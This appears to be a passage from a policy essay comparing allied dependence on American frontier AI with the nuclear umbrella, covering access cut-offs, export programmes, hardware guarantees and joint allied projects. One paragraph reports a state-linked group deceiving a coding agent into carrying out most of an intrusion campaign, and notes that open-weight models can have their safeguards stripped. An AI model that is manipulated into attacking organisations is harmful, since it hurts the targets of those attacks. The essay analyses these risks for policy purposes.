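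Allies keep their access to American models under this rule, but data centre operators in allied countries have to obey it. The rule also affects allies by assuming that the department may regulate a service supplied over the internet, which was in doubt in June. However, WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had earlier advised the opposite about computing power.

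The department also formally rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which it had never enforced. The rule would have sorted countries into three tiers and given 18 close allies preferential access. Many other allies had resented being in the middle tier, but with a published list they would at least have known what access to expect.

### What a cut-off means for cyber defence

The importance of these interruptions depends on how much a country needs frontier models to protect its computers. Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, argue that access to these models is becoming part of national cyber defence. They published their article as a draft before peer review because the subject was moving so quickly.

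Their evidence on attackers begins with a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A group that the company linked to the Chinese state had tricked Anthropic's coding agent into attacking about 30 organisations, and the AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that within 18 months the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it, at about £65 an attempt.

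Attackers can get such help whatever Washington decides. They can open ordinary accounts and lie about their purpose, as that group did, or they can use open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and strip of safeguards. A country that has lost access to the best closed models could therefore face attacks made with nearly equivalent ones, without the best tools to defend itself.

The disadvantage depends on how good the open models are. In July 2026 British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, on a simulated corporate network that took 32 steps to control fully. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models did so in six or seven. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have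 got less out of them. The gap also limits attackers who have only an open model, so the greatest danger comes from states that have their own frontier models or can get around the safeguards of American ones.

Woodward and Rogoyski describe the exposure as mostly a future one, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5, that weaker models could find the same flaws, supports this view. If it is right, cyber defenders lost little when Fable 5 became unavailable. The loss of Mythos 5 was more serious, since Anthropic claims that this model finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other.

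Almost no other country can build a rival frontier model. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for these models, and a single training run is on course to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Middle powers, meaning significant states with no frontier developer of their own, can more realistically run open-weight or licensed models on computers they control, for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. That would cover much routine defence, such as sorting alerts and reviewing code, but Woodward and Rogoyski call it "a floor, not parity".

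Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. The European Union built its own system, Galileo, at great expense, although most of its members were American allies. Woodward and Rogoyski think assurances about AI are even harder to believe, because private firms own the models and answer to shareholders as well as to their government. Those firms earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so they have good reason not to cut off foreign customers, but in June the government overrode that interest within a day.

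Open-weight models are the usual fallback if access is cut off again, but they could be restricted too. In July 2026 the United States was reported to be considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and 179 founders and member companies of an American technology association wrote to the administration to argue for continued access. If Washington also came to decide which foreign models its allies may use, they would depend on the same government for both the American service and the fallback. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise countries to negotiate guarantees of access and also to keep copies of the open models they have lawfully obtained, together with the computers to run them, because no foreign government can switch off a copy on a country's own machines.

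## Would an "AI umbrella" resemble the nuclear one?

The foreign organisations that lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 were customers, and no treaty promised them that access. People who speak of an "AI umbrella" mean a firmer commitment, but they use the phrase for at least three arrangements.

A leading state could use its own AI to protect its allies, for instance by finding the weak points in their power grids before an attacker does. This arrangement comes closest to the nuclear umbrella, because the ally doesn't need its own advanced model and depends on the protector's decision to act.

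A leading state could also let its allies' hospitals, companies and armed forces use its AI models directly. This resembles nuclear sharing, in which allied crews would operate a weapon that the United States can lock. But a hospital in Belgium can use an American model every day, whereas the country's pilots would receive a live bomb only in a war.

A leading state could also share decisions about what to build, who may use it and when to stop. NATO has never shared the decision to launch nuclear weapons. The proposed Multilateral Force would have come closest, but governments could not agree on who would give the order. An ally that insisted on deciding for itself had to build its own nuclear force, as France did. The AI equivalent would be a frontier model that allies develop without the United States. Such a model would replace the umbrella, but the possibility of building one might get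 allies better terms, as talk of a bomb did for South Korea.

### Selling access to allies

The most developed proposals concern access. *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026), by Anton Leicht, Sam Winter-Levy, Liam Patell and Sarosh Nagar for the Foundation for American Innovation, sets out a plan for American exports. It argues that companies left to themselves will sell to the most lucrative customers, who may not matter most to American strategy. It therefore recommends that Washington organise exporters into consortia, send diplomats to find buyers and ease their worries about sovereignty, and help to finance projects. The programme would concentrate on treaty allies and important undecided countries in the Global South. It aims to make the United States the world's default supplier before China can offer a credible alternative.

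The US government has begun its own programme. According to the Atlantic Council, it includes public financing, a technology branch of the Peace Corps and a scheme to bring partner countries' leading AI companies into the American system.

The main objection is that buyers may not be able to leave. The Washington Examiner commentary *America has a plan to win the AI export race* supports the programme but concedes that the choice of vendor "becomes nearly impossible to reverse once the infrastructure is in place". This gives exporters a reason to hurry and importers a reason to settle the terms first.

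Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, takes the importer's side in *Import Imperatives*. He distinguishes three dangers, each with a different remedy:

- A supplier may raise prices or sell a weaker product. The remedy is to be able to switch suppliers.
- A supplier may ration access, because computing power is scarce and it prefers other uses for it. Buying from several countries and building some data centres at home would help.
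- A supplier may cut the country off. A government can keep a few secure systems of its own for national security, and a weaker allied model in reserve.

Leicht admits that no country can fully escape the danger of a cut-off. He thinks a state that ran its whole economy on domestic models in peacetime would be bankrupt by the time it needed them.

In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he explained how an ally might bargain for access. AI companies are short of computing power to serve their customers. A country that could get a one-gigawatt data centre running within one to two years could ask in return for parity, meaning that any model on sale in the United States would also go on sale there. He would make the deal with the company rather than the US government. A technology agreement between Britain and the United States faltered after American negotiators brought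 food safety standards into the talks. A company with a foreign data centre to protect would have its own reasons to lobby Washington.

Parity is a narrow promise, as Leicht acknowledges. The June order did not breach it, since Americans lost Fable 5 as well. Parity also would not cover models that only selected organisations may use, such as Mythos 5. He thinks allies would have to meet American security standards, including rules about ties to China, to get access to those models.

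### Chips in exchange for access

A post from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, assumes a much larger American lead. Its author expects American companies to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, and gives the example of the United States producing 99% of the world's output. The post argues that middle powers should use their leverage before that happens. They supply the chips and chipmaking machines that the United States needs to stay ahead of China, and should keep supplying them only if they get frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces.

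Allies would back this bargain by threatening to supply China instead, which the author admits is well outside what governments now consider. The threat would also lose its force once the United States no longer needed allied chips. So the post proposes that allies acquire the means to destroy American data centres, and use them if Washington withdraws access.

The author does not pursue an obvious difficulty with these "kill switches". De Gaulle doubted that an American president would risk New York for Paris. For the switches to work as a deterrent, Washington would have to believe that the Dutch or South Korean government would attack American territory over a lost service, even though the attack might bring retaliation and would certainly not restore the service. The United States would also have to let its allies acquire this power over it.

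As a second line of defence, the post suggests that allies demand a superintelligence built to refuse any order to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States might give up little by agreeing if it has no wish to attack its allies. But the post acknowledges that the refusal would guarantee nothing if Americans could override it by retraining the system or building another. To make the refusal binding, Americans would have to hand military and political power permanently to a machine, which the post concedes might seem insane to them.

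### Promises that a leader could not break

A country leading in AI could also try to make its restraint believable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might assure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper focuses on adversaries, because a frightened adversary might start a war to stop the United States from developing such AI first. Allies would have less reason to fear an attack, but they would find the promise just as hard to believe.

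Patell and Guest identify two reasons for that difficulty. AI may change the balance of power so much that today's penalties for breaking a promise no longer matter. The people in charge may also change, or want different things once they have overwhelming power. Money spent now to show good intentions is weak evidence, because an aggressive government would be willing to spend it too and break its word later.

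They find more promise in a deposit that the United States would lose by misbehaving. It could place a large number of AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely for as long as it kept its word. If it attacked anyone, the host would seize or destroy the chips. The deposit would have to be enormous to matter, though. If the American economy grew tenfold, a deposit worth 5% of it today would be worth only 0.5%. A government with overwhelming force might also take the chips back.

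Another of their measures is to write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how a model should behave. This would signal intent, but developers cannot yet make models follow such documents reliably, and outsiders could not know whether there was also a secret model without the rule.

The most technical proposal builds the promise into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small extra processor that checks what an AI chip is doing and is sealed with it in a tamper-proof case. The processor could prove to outsiders that a computation followed agreed rules, or block one that did not. The chip would accept new rules only if all, or a large share, of the participating governments had signed them cryptographically, so no state could change them alone.

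Aarne and Petrie see several uses that would matter to allies. A developer could place a copy of its model on another country's chips so that the developer could not take it back and the host country could not steal it. Each group of states could also hold a licence that the others' chips need to keep working, giving weaker states a veto to bargain with. Of the proposals, this comes closest to giving allies the control over use that allies under NATO's nuclear umbrella never had.

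Nobody has yet built such chips to a standard that rival governments would trust, and the leading state would have to agree to use them. Aarne and Petrie also expect that state to prefer a weaker promise, which they call a sovereignty guarantee. It would keep its lead but commit, for example, not to develop technology that could neutralise other countries' nuclear weapons. They note that this would benefit states under a nuclear umbrella as well as nuclear powers. But it would do little to protect American allies from the United States, because their umbrella is American.

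### Shared projects

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together in a US-led public-private partnership. Access to advanced chips would be the allies' main reason to join. The partnership might be more legitimate than a project run by one state or by large technology companies, but its members would face the same dispute over control that helped end the Multilateral Force. The allies would have a share in the project but no control over it if the United States could always decide alone, and the United States would have little reason to join if it could not. Such institutions may also take years or decades to build, according to the paper.

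Allies could instead develop advanced AI together without the United States. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that middle powers must otherwise either depend on foreign systems or be weak without them. Its economic argument is that running a model costs more as the number of users grows, but training it costs the same for one country or for twenty, so countries that share the training cost can afford a model that none could alone. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and the blueprint suggests that a well-funded project could attract many of them.

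In *The Moonshot*, written days after the June order, Leicht estimates that the idea would cost about $500 billion over four years. He says this is a guess at the order of magnitude, and the parts of his estimate add up to roughly that total.

| Item | Estimate, billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, in secure data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to keep voters, regions and industries on side | 80 |
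| Staff, many of them hired from American companies | 65 |
| Computing power to use before the data centres open | 25 |
| Purchase of existing AI companies | 25 |
| Electricity and power supply | 13 |
| American AI agents to help with the early work | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

The two plans differ greatly in scale. The blueprint relies partly on five European "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 chips by 2027. Together they would have about half a million chips, a sixth of what Leicht thinks necessary. The blueprint's contributors hope that clever methods can make up some of the difference, and they accept that keeping up would probably take much more money. Leicht thinks a company with more computing power would find any such method first. Brookings' *Middle Power AI Agency* supports the worry about scale, reporting that five American technology companies are expected to make more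 than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026 alone.

The chips would come from an American company, and Washington could block the sale. To counter this, Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", a threat by the coalition to withhold chipmaking machines and materials that American suppliers need. The United States could also offer individual members a better deal to leave the coalition. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, and would start with the European Union, Canada and Australia.

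Leicht does not expect anyone to build it. He told 80,000 Hours that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the price. He also doubts the value of a cheaper project that stays a few months behind the leaders. If Washington restricts access to the best models, he argues, a second-best model will not be good enough, and if it does not, countries would do better to buy American ones. In a reply in *The Future’s Not Set*, guywj praises the essay but warns that it risks becoming a case for doing nothing. That risk is real, because a project that falls short of the frontier could still give a government a model to run if it lost access to American ones, and a stronger position in negotiations.

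### The five questions, asked of AI

The five questions about protectors and allies show where AI customers are better or worse placed than nuclear allies. The last column would apply to an ally that had won a contract for access in return for hosting data centres or supplying chips.

| | NATO host of US bombs | Buyer of US AI, late 2026 | Ally with an access contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power checked? | Partly | Only by American courts and Congress | Partly, by the contract and the ally's own leverage |
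| A say? | In planning, not launch | No recognised right | Over its own territory and exports |
| Can leave? | Yes, at a high price if exposed | Yes, but the price rises with use | Yes, with a costly investment at risk |
| Cooperation needed? | Yes | Yes, for revenue and chips | Yes, more directly |
| Another protector? | Britain or France, weakly | China, or open-weight models | The same |

The biggest difference is how much say allies have. AI has no equivalent of the Nuclear Planning Group where allied ministers could question a planned restriction before it takes effect, so Britain had to rely on private lobbying.

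The nuclear allies also had leverage that AI customers lack. ChinaTalk's *Will Everyone Get Nukes* argues that the United States extended its umbrella out of self-interest, because it wanted open markets and friendly governments. It also wanted allies not to build bombs, so they could offer restraint in exchange for a guarantee. No treaty forbids Germany or Japan to build a frontier AI model. They have not done so mainly because it is too expensive, so Washington has little reason to offer them anything in return for holding back. A credible allied project would change that, as nuclear latency did for Japan.

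### Small cuts and large ones

Washington can reduce an ally's access to AI by degrees, through a delayed release, a weaker version, a higher price or a limit on use, but it cannot partly retaliate for the destruction of an allied city. This makes a threat to withhold AI easier to believe than a threat to end an alliance, and so more useful for getting concessions.

Suppose Washington wants a trade concession from which it would gain 5 and the ally would lose 6. If the alliance ended, the ally would lose 100, but Washington would lose 50, so the ally does not believe a threat to end it and refuses. If Washington delayed the next AI models by six months, the ally would lose 10 and Washington only 1. The ally has good reason to believe this threat and is better off conceding. The figures are invented, but they show how a much smaller power to harm can produce more interference.

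The nuclear guarantee also has parts that a president can reduce one at a time, so the contrast is not absolute. In 2026 the Trump administration linked troops in Europe to allies' support over Iran, and allies have long treated a missing word in a communiqué as a bad sign. Small cuts also have an advantage for the ally, because a government that loses access to a model for three weeks learns how dependent it is while it still has time to make other arrangements. A failed nuclear guarantee would not allow that.

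### Use every day, or never

An ally benefits from AI only by using it, whereas nuclear weapons protect it as long as nobody uses them. Daily use gives the ally visible benefits and a record of how the supplier behaves. Thirty months of uninterrupted service is at least some evidence that a supplier is reliable, which is more than peace shows about whether a nuclear promise would be kept, since peace is almost no evidence of that.

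Daily use also gives the supplier more chances to interfere. Abecassis and colleagues say a supplier could copy sensitive data, degrade the service or build its own values into models that many other products rely on. American control of a bomb at Kleine Brogel does not affect how Belgium processes tax returns or treats patients, but an AI model could affect both without any official in Washington making a threat.

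According to a Forethought piece, heavy use protects an ally, because the more the ally buys, the more a company loses by cutting it off. But the ally's own losses from a cutoff also grow, probably faster. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the United States could cut off a dependent country with much less harm to itself than that country could do in return. A company with customers in a hundred countries can survive losing one, but a health service reorganised around a model can't replace it in a week.

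### Private owners

A president controls nuclear weapons directly, but private companies own the leading AI models. This partly helps allies, because several American companies compete for their business. An ally may also be able to enforce a contract in court, which it cannot do with a nuclear promise.

However, all these companies must obey the same government, as Anthropic did in June, and an official order would probably excuse any of them from fulfilling a contract. Companies can also restrict access for their own reasons. Leicht notes that Anthropic has limited the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones, which would hinder an allied project even if Washington did nothing. Either the company or its government could therefore interfere with an AI customer, whereas a nuclear ally faces that risk only from a government.

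Private ownership may not last in its present form. Leicht expects the American government to take stakes in AI companies and tie them closely to its intelligence agencies. The commercial motive that now protects foreign customers would then matter less.

### What an ally holds in its own hands

A country that hosts a foreign data centre, like one that hosts foreign nuclear bombs, can block their use but cannot order it. The host could cut the electricity or seize the building, but it could not necessarily run the model inside, because the owner can encrypt the weights, much as permissive action links make a stolen bomb useless. If the owner could not disable the chips, the host government could still use them for open-weight models.

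Hosting a data centre can also draw an ally into another country's conflict. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rival powers would sabotage any state's bid to dominate through AI. If they are right, a country that hosted the computers for such a bid could become a target, as West Germans feared they would when Pershing missiles arrived.

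Control over chip supplies gives allies stronger leverage. The AI industry depends on components that only allies make, since the most advanced chipmaking machines come from the Netherlands and many of the memory chips from South Korea. The American nuclear arsenal has had no such dependence. Aarne and Petrie point out that no single state has a complete supply chain for frontier chips.

This leverage works slowly, because chips that American companies already own would keep running after an embargo, while a cut in access takes effect the same day. It is also unevenly spread. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have a great deal of it, while Portugal and Estonia have almost none. A smaller ally would depend on the larger ones to use their leverage on its behalf, which is a familiar problem in alliances.

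An ally can also hold open-weight models, which it can use as soon as it downloads them. Nobody ever offered non-nuclear allies a ready-made weapon of the previous year's design.

The value of open models as a fallback depends on how far they lag behind the leading models and on whether developers keep releasing new ones. Abecassis and colleagues put the lag at about three months for some abilities, but at more than six months in their overall comparison. They expect security agencies to press developers to stop releasing open models as the models become more dangerous. Leicht adds that second-place developers learn a good deal by using and imitating the leading models, which they could not do if those models were kept secret. Open models are therefore a good fallback during a short dispute, but an ally could not count on them after several years without access to the leading models.

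### An invulnerable protector

A president has reason to fear for New York only as long as enemy nuclear weapons could survive an American first strike. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) warns that a large lead in AI could end this vulnerability, since the leading state might become able to cripple its rival's nuclear forces.

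Others doubt it. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites Edward Geist, who thinks AI may be at least as good at deception as at detection, and so may make hidden missiles harder to find. Patell and Guest think it is unclear whether any lead in AI could reduce the harm from retaliation to a tolerable level, because many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. A planner would have to be confident of destroying nearly every missile and submarine at the first attempt, without being able to rehearse against the real enemy.

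If it did happen, however, the allies' oldest worry would disappear, because a president who did not have to fear for New York could defend Warsaw at little risk. In the earlier calculation, the chance of retaliation would rise from a few per cent to near certainty, which would meet the 95% that Healey said was needed to reassure Europeans.

Yet the same change would remove much of what has restrained the United States in dealing with its allies. It valued them because it needed their territory, soldiers and factories against a dangerous rival. Without that rival, it would need them less, and they would have no other protector to turn to. They would be almost perfectly protected but almost completely dependent, like the slave with the kind master. The allies might be even worse off while the lead was growing, because a rival that expected to lose its deterrent would have a reason to attack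 first.

### Does the third premise hold?

Whether relying on a benevolent leader in AI would resemble relying on a nuclear umbrella in the ways that matter depends on the size of the lead.

If the American lead is modest, with models some months ahead of Chinese and open ones, AI dependence is in several ways milder than nuclear dependence. Allies can see what they are getting, they have a fallback, and as a group they control something the leader needs. Losing a model for three weeks is also less serious than losing a war. But the nuclear umbrella came with treaties, troops, a planning group and a year's notice of withdrawal. AI customers had none of these at the end of 2026, and a letter from one department could end their access within hours. The premise could become true of a modest lead if allies obtained something similar, but it was not true of the arrangements they had then.

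The premise fails if the United States has an overwhelming lead, because it would no longer have a serious rival or much need of its allies. A defender could point out that the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 to subjugate western Europe. That is evidence about American intentions, but the monopoly was brief, the arsenal was small, and a large Soviet army stood in the middle of Europe, so Washington still had good reason to want willing partners. Patell and Guest conclude that a credible promise of restraint is difficult when everyone is certain that the leader alone will have the power.

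Nobody knows whether such a lead is coming. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* claims that once AI does most of the work of improving AI, the leader's advantage can only grow. Leicht thinks that could happen, but points out that a lead of a few months matters little while a new product still takes two years to reach the market.

Whether the American lead in AI is growing or shrinking matters as much as its size. Ikenberry traced American restraint after 1945 to the expectation that the American lead would shrink, as the nuclear lead did. A government that expects its lead in AI to grow has no such reason to limit its own power, since it can get better terms by waiting. Allies do better to bargain early, because their chips, markets and diplomatic support are worth most to the United States while its lead is still modest. An ally that accepted dependence now because it resembled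 the nuclear umbrella might find a few years later that it no longer did, and that it had little left to bargain with.
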